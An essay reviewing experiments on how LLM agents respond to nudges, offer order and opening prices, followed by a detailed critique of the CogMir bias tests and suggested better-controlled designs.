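In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a web browser with two product pages open in separate tabs. The agent could click, scroll and type, and the trial ended when the agent added a product to the cart or had taken ten actions. The researchers combined 50 pairs of products with ten nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!", and put each nudge on one product, the other or neither. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

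They also ran versions in which the two products had the same rating, or the same rating and price. The table shows how many percentage points a nudge added to a product's chance of selection:

| | Original pairs | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested |

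Matching the prices also served as a placebo test. Once the displayed prices were equal, agents no longer favoured the product that had originally been cheaper, so they had been responding to the price itself and not to some other feature of cheaper products.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents' choices are strongly biased, and often several times as sensitive to nudges as people's. But the nudges tested include "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and free shipping, which are real benefits, and a warning that the product cannot be returned, which is a real drawback. When ratings and prices are equal, even weak information is a sensible tie-breaker. An agent that always used it would show a very large effect without leaving its customer worse off.

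The comparison between the size of the models' reactions and people's is also doubtful. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which can make a model with a slight preference choose the same option almost every time. Low temperature can't fully explain the strong reactions, because OpenAI's reasoning models ran at temperature 1 and some still reacted strongly. The human data came from 30 people who made 50 choices each, and only the effect of nudges was statistically significant.

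A better measure of harm is how much more an agent will pay because of a nudge. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, an "Overall Pick" tag was worth a price increase of 92% to Claude Sonnet 4, 65% to GPT-4.1 and 138% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers assigned the tag at random, but the agents could not detect this, and in a real shop the tag may indicate quality. Paying more for a tagged product may therefore be reasonable, though perhaps not 138% more.

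Instructions seem to reduce the effect of nudges more than they reduce position bias. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, nudges had almost no effect. Agents may treat a recommendation as information they can discount, while their preference for a position may be more like a habit. The two experiments used different shops and mostly different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

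Preselecting an option nudges an agent without adding any claim about quality. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents using a graphical interface chose the target product about 50% of the time without a nudge, as expected from the counterbalanced design. When the page preselected that product, they chose it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a high level of reasoning.

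None of these experiments tests a price anchor in the usual sense, such as a crossed-out "was $90" beside a price of $60. Allouah, Cherep and their colleagues varied the price the customer would actually pay, which ought to affect the decision.

### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays. Its task is to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. An order that misses any requirement has no value, so the researchers can calculate how much each purchase benefits the customer.

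When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Depending on the model and market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, but the ratio was 4.5 in the least extreme case. There, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

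The agents' preference for the first offer doesn't fit the label "anchoring" it was given, because no estimate is moving towards a number. The agents may stop looking once an offer is good enough, which is reasonable if they don't know whether another will come. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent that exactly three offers will arrive and making the last one the cheapest. Delivering all three offers in a single message, in random order, would show whether the agent still prefers the first when it has nothing to wait for.

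Accepting an early offer does little harm when all the sellers are suitable. GPT-4.1 came very close to the best possible result when the software showed it the three best-matching businesses. With ordinary search in the restaurant market, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that more results lead to more early offers from unsuitable sellers, but they did not test this separately. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so poor choices about whom to contact may also explain the losses.

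### Opening offers

In negotiation, the opening price is an obvious anchor. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reports games in which a GPT-4 seller named a price, a GPT-4 buyer replied with an offer, and the two then took turns. The rank correlation between the opening and final prices was 0.716. But the seller chose its own opening price, so something else could have influenced both prices.

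*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) fixed the seller's opening price for a camera at either $550 or $520. The final price was generally higher with the $550 opening, and it was lowest when the buyer made the first offer. These results show that the opening offer affects the final price, but not that it biases the buyer's judgement.

A high opening price can be evidence that the seller's limit, the lowest price they would accept, is also high. Suppose the buyer thinks the limit is equally likely to be $400 or $500. If 80% of sellers with a $500 limit open at $550, and 40% of those with a $400 limit do, an opening of $550 raises the probability of the higher limit from 50% to 67%. If all the others open at $520, an opening of $520 lowers that probability to 25%. A sensible buyer should therefore expect to pay more after hearing $550. This inference is still reasonable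 when the experimenter sets the opening price, because the buyer does not know that the experimenter chose it.

The opening offer can also affect the final price without changing what either agent believes. In the GPT-4 games, agents tended to propose the average of the last two offers. If the seller opens at $80, the buyer replies with $20 and both then follow this rule, they settle at (80 + 2 × 20) ÷ 3, or $40. If the seller opens at $50 and the buyer still replies with $20, they settle at $30. The anchoring index would be the $10 difference in final prices divided by the $30 difference in opening offers, or 0.33. This is within the typical human range, even though the agents are only following a rule for making concessions.

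To isolate anchoring, the experimenter could tell the buyer that software drew the opening price at random, regardless of the seller's limit. In separate runs, the buyer would estimate what the camera is worth immediately after hearing the opening price. If the estimate still moves towards that price, neither inference about the seller nor a concession rule explains the shift.

Some experiments tell the seller to use anchoring, as *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* does in two of its three conditions. Although this instruction doesn't lead the buyer, it may also make the seller argue more forcefully, so the buyer could be responding to that as well as to the anchor.

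*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares opening offers in supply-chain negotiations with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. This benchmark shows how much of an offer the available information can justify. Final payment terms stayed close to the opening proposals whatever type of buyer the seller faced, while quantities changed more. The paper describes this pattern without treating it as proof of a bias, which seems right because the correlations alone don't show why payment terms changed so little.

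### Whether answers predict actions

Nobody seems to have shown that a model's score on a question-and-answer bias test predicts what it buys or which deals it accepts. The closest work compares models' stated preferences with their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) measures the gap between the principle a model states and the one its choices imply, but had to exclude Claude because it was too neutral to have a consistent stated preference. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) measured stated preferences with survey ratings and revealed preferences with bets. It acknowledges that this makes direct comparison difficult, since any difference could come from the format. The bets were also answers to prompts rather than purchases made with tools.

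People's answers do not always predict their behaviour either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that people's explicit attitudes correlate only weakly, at about 0.15 to 0.25, with their scores on tests of implicit bias.

Even tests that all end in a purchase can disagree about the same model. GPT-4.1 took part in three of the experiments above, in the mock shop, the browser tabs and the simulated market:

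| What GPT-4.1 chose between | Order preference |
|---|---|
| Eight products in a grid | Strongly favoured the top left |
| Two products with the same rating and price, in separate tabs | Favoured the one it viewed second, by 13.6 points |
| Three identical businesses in search results | Almost none |
| Offers arriving one after another | Favoured the first |

If a questionnaire had found that GPT-4.1 favours the first option, that result would have predicted the model's behaviour correctly in two of these situations and incorrectly in the others. Order preference is probably not a single trait that stays consistent across tasks.

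To test whether answers predict actions, an experimenter could put the same product listings into a plain question and into a working shop, then give both to 20 or more models. If the models most influenced by a tag or a position in the question were also the most influenced in the shop, the simpler test would be a useful first screen. In 2025, researchers found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire. The shopping agents in the grocery experiment could take the same questionnaire in separate runs, to show whether the passages that raise the scores most also lead to the least healthy baskets.

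## Seven published bias tests checked step by step

CogMir, the framework behind the herd and message-passing tests mentioned earlier, is a good candidate for a full check because its paper prints a sample prompt for every test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built CogMir to find out whether agents are irrational in the same ways as people. Their paper, *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

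The project starts from an argument in evolutionary psychology that some human biases help people live and work together. Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model's systematic errors, which they call hallucinations, could do the same for agents. They tested seven biases, five of which they class as prosocial, meaning helpful to others. They concluded that agents closely match people on those five and differ from people on the other two.

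### The materials and the bias rate

CogMir has six datasets of 100 items each: questions with known answers, questions that nobody can answer yet, short stories, social scenarios, actions such as borrowing a tissue, and identities such as a first-year engineering student. Except for the factual questions, models such as GPT-4 wrote the material that fills the gaps in the prompts, and the researchers reviewed it by hand.

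All the tests use one score:

bias rate = M ÷ N

M is the number of times the agent shows the bias, and N is the number of distinct questions multiplied by the number of repetitions. With 100 questions asked ten times each, N is 1,000.

This rate is informative only if we know what the agent does without the trigger because, unlike a framing score or an anchoring index, it doesn't subtract anything.

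M can come from an answer key, a program, a person or another model. Human and model judges are given the bias's name and definition and asked whether the agent showed it, which may make them more likely to see it. A neutral question, such as whether the agent's rating went up, would be safer.

| Test | What the agent reads | Published bias rates |
|---|---|---|
| Herd | Seven people give the same answer | 0–7% on known questions, 0–99.9% on unanswerable ones |
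| Authority | An expert of higher status says the answer is B | Shown only in a chart |
| Ben Franklin | One of two competitors does the other a favour | 66–90% |
| Confirmation | It believes a cup is worth $1,000, then sees offers of $50 and $250 | 99–100% |
| Halo | A best friend and a stranger suggest different answers | 4–100% |
| Rumour chain | A message to pass on | 0–76%, for two models only |
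| Gambler's fallacy | It has picked B several times and always lost | 0% for six models, 93% for GPT-3.5 |

The seven models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Medium, Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all at temperature 1. They date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the prompts and the lessons from them are still usable.

### Seven people who say B

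In the herd test, the agent is in a room with other participants of the same educational background. They say one after another that B is correct, and then the agent answers. For the known questions, the correct answer was always A.

Liu and colleagues kept a known question only if every model answered it correctly 50 times out of 50. This screening is the study's best feature because it shows that the models choose A without outside influence, so the missing baseline hardly matters for these questions. But a model that errs 2% of the time would still pass about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), so rates of 1% or 2% are weak evidence of any influence.

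The table gives the percentage of B answers under most of the scripts. For the unanswerable questions, the paper still calls the peers "right" or "wrong", which presumably means A or B.

| Model | Known: all 7 say B | Known: one of 7 says A | Unanswerable: all 7 say B | Unanswerable: one of 7 says A | Unanswerable: one of 7 says "do not know" | Unanswerable: all 49 say B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
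| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 59.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 58.1 | 23.5 | 5.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 36.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 42.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude 2.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30.5 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.0 | 19.1 | 31.2 | 92.9 | 96.6 | 26.5 |

Liu and colleagues compare these rates with a figure of 36% for Asch's volunteers and report that, averaged over all the scripts, agents conform about as much as people. The average of all 56 published rates is 28%, which is fairly close to the human figure, but it combines averages of 5% on the known questions and 51% on the unanswerable ones. The known questions are the fair comparison because Asch's lines also had obvious right answers. When all seven peers answered the known questions wrongly, the models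 followed them only 2% of the time on average, which is close to the opposite of the conclusion in the paper's summary.

GPT-4's rise from 0% to 99.9% is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Unanswerable questions have no wrong answers, so the rate is the percentage of B answers, and the paper doesn't report that percentage without peers. In six of the nine such questions in the appendix, A is "yes" and B is "no", including whether China will win the World Cup in 2060 and whether the United States will. A sensible forecaster would answer "no" to both even without peers, and those answers would count as conformity.

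The low rates are just as odd. Mixtral and Mistral Medium never chose B when all seven peers did. If they chose A every time, they predicted that both China and the United States would win the 2060 World Cup. They may instead have declined to answer, which the dataset's description allows for, but the paper doesn't report how many refusals there were. Refusals are easy to miscount. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the software at first recorded refusals as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes, and this error hid the main finding of one experiment.

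The test still shows clearly that the peers' script changed what Mixtral and Gemini wrote. The questions and the order of the options were the same under every script, so a model with a fixed preference for A or B would have had the same rate throughout. When one of the seven peers dissented, Mixtral's rate went from 0% to 100% and Gemini's from 31% to 93%. Even if only the 100 questions count as independent, the margin of error on each rate is at most about ten points. There is no such evidence for Claude 2.0, which answered B about 99% of the time under every script.

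The change is in the opposite direction to Asch's result, where a dissenter made volunteers conform less. Liu and colleagues suggest that models find a unanimous group suspicious and trust it more once somebody disagrees. That is possible, but it doesn't fit GPT-4, whose rate fell by 40 points when one peer said "do not know". That answer may have made it more acceptable for GPT-4 to say the same. The paper also reports that group size made a marginal difference, although Claude 3 Opus went from 0.5% with seven peers to 31.3% with 49.

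Liu and colleagues also ran the herd test as a survey, in which one sentence said that all the others chose B. They report that the results matched those from the dialogue but give no figures. If the results do match, the dialogue format did not cause them. But the peers choose B in both formats, so the match cannot rule out a preference for B.

A published exchange with GPT-4 seems to use a better design. GPT-4 first predicted rain in New York on a day in 2027, which was option B. After reading that seven others had chosen A, it switched to A because "majority consensus might indicate shared knowledge or insight". If the peers had opposed the model's first answer in every run, 99.9% would be the rate at which it switched, which would be much stronger evidence. But the paper describes peers who always say B, which suggests that not every run worked this way.

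The smallest change that would settle whether the peers influence the agent would be to have them say A in half the runs, so that a preference for either letter cancels out. Even then, the test would not show bias, because following seven people is often reasonable when the agent has no answer of its own.

CoBRA, a later toolkit also with Liu as first author, randomises the order and labels of the options. This fixes the earlier problem with option letters, but the test still lacks a baseline. The agent reads that everybody else in the room agrees with a claim, such as that cryptocurrencies are a scam, and rates its own agreement. No version of the test omits the other people's opinions, so an agent that already agreed with the claim would appear to be following the group.

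### Status or expertise

In the authority test, the agent plays an inferior role, such as student, and the speaker plays a superior one, such as teacher. The agent answers a question, the speaker replies, "As an expert, I confirm that the answer should be B", and the agent answers again. Five pairs of roles, 200 questions and ten repetitions make 10,000 runs.

Most models followed the authority more often than the herd. Liu and colleagues attribute this to heightened sensitivity to social status. However, the prompt also describes the superior as an expert in the relevant field. When nobody else in the room can settle a question, a student has good reason to accept an expert's answer, whatever the expert's rank. On the known questions, accepting B is an error, but it could come from trusting expertise too much rather than from deferring to rank.

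Another weakness of the comparison with the herd test is that the user says B in the authority test, whereas other participants say it in the herd test. Models learn to take their user's statements seriously, so the fact that the speaker is the user may matter more than the title of teacher. Being asked the same question twice may also suggest to the agent that its first answer was wrong.

An experimenter can test the effect of status by changing the speaker from a teacher to a fellow student and keeping the rest of the prompt the same, including the claim to expertise. If the agent then switches to B less often, the speaker's status affects its answer. Removing the claim to expertise while keeping the teacher would measure the effect of that claim.

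Titles such as "expert" are also a crude way to tell an agent whom to trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* introduces KAIROS, a simulated quiz contest in which peers vary in reliability and the experimenter controls which peers are experts and which are novices. A design like this could show whether an agent still defers to an expert whose answers have been no better than a novice's.

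### Who lent the pen?

The Ben Franklin effect is named after Benjamin Franklin, who noticed it in dealings with political rivals. People tend to like somebody more after doing that person a favour, supposedly because they justify the effort to themselves. Liking somebody who has done *you* a favour is ordinary gratitude and needs no such explanation. A test of the effect therefore depends on who does the favour, and the CogMir paper is inconsistent about this:

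| Place in the paper | Who does the favour |
|---|---|
| Main description | The person the agent then rates |
| Description of the scenario dataset | The agent, who lends a pen |
| Survey prompt | The competitor, if the action is "lend a pen" |
| Simulation prompt | The agent, from whom the competitor borrows a pen |

According to the results table, the published rates, from 66% for Mixtral to 90% for Mistral Medium, come from the survey form, so some or all of them may measure gratitude.

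The rating scale adds a small bias of its own. The agent's initial liking for its competitor is a random number from 1 to 10, and its new rating can be from 1 to 11, which sensibly leaves room for a rise from any starting point. But an agent that picked its new rating at random would rate the competitor higher 50% of the time and lower only 41% of the time. If a rise counts as the bias, the rates should be compared with at least 50%, not zero.

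The study also included a control group whose prompt left out the favour, but the paper doesn't report that group's results separately. Even with those results, we couldn't tell the effect of a favour from the effect of any friendly contact between two rivals.

A better control would keep the contact with the competitor and change only who lends the pen. The competitor would ask the room for a pen in both versions, and either the agent or a third candidate would lend it. Because the competitor's behaviour is identical, gratitude can't be the reason if the agent's liking rises more when it lent the pen itself, and the result would at least resemble the Ben Franklin effect.

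### A thousand-dollar cup

The confirmation test tells the agent that it thinks a water cup is worth $1,000. The agent then sees two offers, A for $50 and B for $250, and must choose which price to pay. All seven models scored between 98.9% and 100%. The paper doesn't specify which choice counts as biased, but it is presumably the $250 offer.

$250 is the answer consistent with the premise. An agent that accepts a valuation of $1,000 and picks the nearest offer has followed the prompt, just as an agent told it is a nurse answers as a nurse. If the higher offer was always B, as in the published example, a program that always wrote B would also score 100%. There is also no control result for these rates, so we don't know how many models would have picked $250 with no mention of $1,000.

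In the simulation form of the prompt, the line about $1,000 reads "I think it is worth" that amount, so the belief seems to be the researcher's rather than the agent's. An agent that goes along with it may be deferring to someone else's valuation, in which case the prompt tests a different bias.

Adding a version with no stated belief, and swapping the two offers in half the runs, would show whether the $1,000 has any effect. The experiment would still test anchoring more than confirmation bias, because the agent has no evidence to accept or reject. Replacing the offers with two equally detailed appraisals, one supporting $1,000 and the other $50, would supply that evidence. Half the agents would start out believing the price is $1,000 and half that it is $50, and all of them would say which appraisal is more reliable.

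In CoBRA, Liu and colleagues replaced the cup task with two others. In one, the agent chooses articles to read on a topic such as the death penalty. The answer options refer to articles that "support my belief", but the agent is never given a belief in the prompt or asked to state one. Its answers are scored as if it agrees with the statement it was given to evaluate.

### A best friend is not a halo

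In a halo effect, a good impression of one quality spreads to an unrelated one, as when people assume that an attractive person is also intelligent. In the published halo prompt, the agent must choose between A and B, which seem equally likely. Ricky, a stranger, suggests B, and Hazel, the agent's best friend, suggests A. The prompt doesn't describe any good quality in either of them that could spread to another.

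Six models chose the friend's answer between 79% and 100% of the time. Without other information, siding with a friend has no downside, and people usually have a better idea of how far to trust a friend than a stranger. The main text mentions "halo identities" and a control group, so some runs may have used better material, but the paper includes neither the identities nor a control result.

Claude 3 Opus scored 4.3%, which the paper interprets as no halo effect. An agent with no preference between Ricky and Hazel should score about 50%, so Opus either sided with the stranger nearly every time, preferred the letter B, or refused to choose. Any of these would be worth reporting, but all of them look like good judgement when the bias rate has no baseline.

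Making both people strangers and giving one of them an irrelevant merit would fix the test. For example, Ricky might be a prize-winning singer and Hazel a singer with no prizes, while the question is about geography. The two should swap answers in half the runs. If the agent still favours the prize-winner, it has let a good impression of someone's singing influence its judgement of their geography.

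### Passing a story along

In the rumour-chain test, 15 agents passed a story from one to the next. Liu and colleagues ran each of ten stories ten times and reported results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt asked each agent to be accurate and to use its own words. The re-run in *The PIMMUR Principles* removed only the request for accuracy.

Three kinds of judge decided whether the meaning had changed:

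| | Model judges | Similarity software | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.37% | 75.76% | 45.50% |
| GPT-4 | 0.07% | 0.00% | 9.50% |

All three found more distortion from GPT-3.5, so that difference is probably real, but the measured amount of distortion depends heavily on the judge. The software counted a message as distorted if its similarity to the original fell below 0.74, a cut-off the paper doesn't explain. The agents also tended to lengthen the stories, and extra detail can lower a similarity score without making anything false.

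The denominators don't seem to match either. Ten stories and ten runs make 100 chains, so the smallest possible rate above zero would be 1%. GPT-4's 0.07% would fit one message out of about 1,500, or the rate could be 7%, with the proportion 0.07 printed as a percentage. GPT-3.5's first two figures fit 37 and 75 out of 99. A reader needs the values of M and N to resolve this.

Liu and colleagues note that people shorten rumours while agents expand them. But people in a rumour experiment usually have to remember what they heard, while each agent has the full text in front of it. The smallest fix to the prompt is to write "Tell the next participant about this message" and leave out both requests. A second test should then have people pass on the same ten stories with the text in view. If people also expand the stories, the difference comes from memory and not from being human.

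### Ten losses in a row

In the last test, the agent learns that the answer to a question is random, with a 50% chance each for A and B. The agent has picked B several times and has always been wrong. The test measures which answer it chooses next.

Six models had a bias rate of 0%. GPT-3.5 scored 93.3% because its answers favored switching to A to improve the chances of winning. Liu and colleagues call this the gambler's fallacy, but it is the opposite mistake. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random process makes up for past results, as in their own example of somebody who sees three heads and expects tails. If B has lost every time, A has won every time, so a gambler who expects the results to even out should stick with B. Switching to A assumes that the run of As will continue.

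This mistake may not be unreasonable. If the process is fair, ten losses in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand, and somebody who has just suffered them might start to doubt the 50%. Switching also does no harm, because both options have the same chance. For the same reason, neither choice of letter can be an error. The only possible error is a false belief about the chances, and the prompt has already stated the correct ones.

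Only the final question needs to change. The experimenter can say that a fair coin decides each answer, without stating the 50% probability, and ask how likely the next answer is to be B. The agent should see a run of As in some conversations, a run of Bs in others and a mixture in the rest. If it gives B a higher probability after a run of As than after a run of Bs, that would show the gambler's fallacy, while a lower probability would show the mistake GPT-3.5 made.

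### Why five tests matched and two did not

Liu and colleagues say that their tests and metrics aren't guaranteed to be perfect and are meant mainly as guidelines. They also acknowledge that many classic experiments had no clear numerical boundaries, which makes it hard to define a metric, can affect how results are interpreted and may hinder replication. The "humans" in their tests are lines of text, and the comparisons with real people rely on published research. These limits are acceptable in a framework that others are supposed to extend, but they make it harder to justify the conclusion that agents are "highly consistent with human beings" on prosocial biases.

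The seven tests don't directly support the theory about hallucinations, because none of them measures how much a model hallucinates or compares the same model when it hallucinates more and when it hallucinates less. It is also unclear why overpaying for a cup would be prosocial.

A simpler explanation for the split between the five biases and the other two is that the agents went along with each prompt. In most of the five "prosocial" tests, the prompt makes the supposedly biased answer the natural one, because the expert says B, the best friend says A, or the agent already believes in a high price. In the other two, the prompt supplies the unbiased answer, through either an instruction to be accurate or a statement that both chances are 50%. An agent that cooperated in this way would look human in the first group and unusually rational in the second.

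Swapping these features would test that explanation. The herd prompt could include the instruction "Answer as accurately as possible, whatever the others say", and the gambler's prompt could include an expert who announces that B is now due. If agents then resisted the herd and committed the gambler's fallacy, the split would depend on the wording of the prompts, not the social value of the biases.
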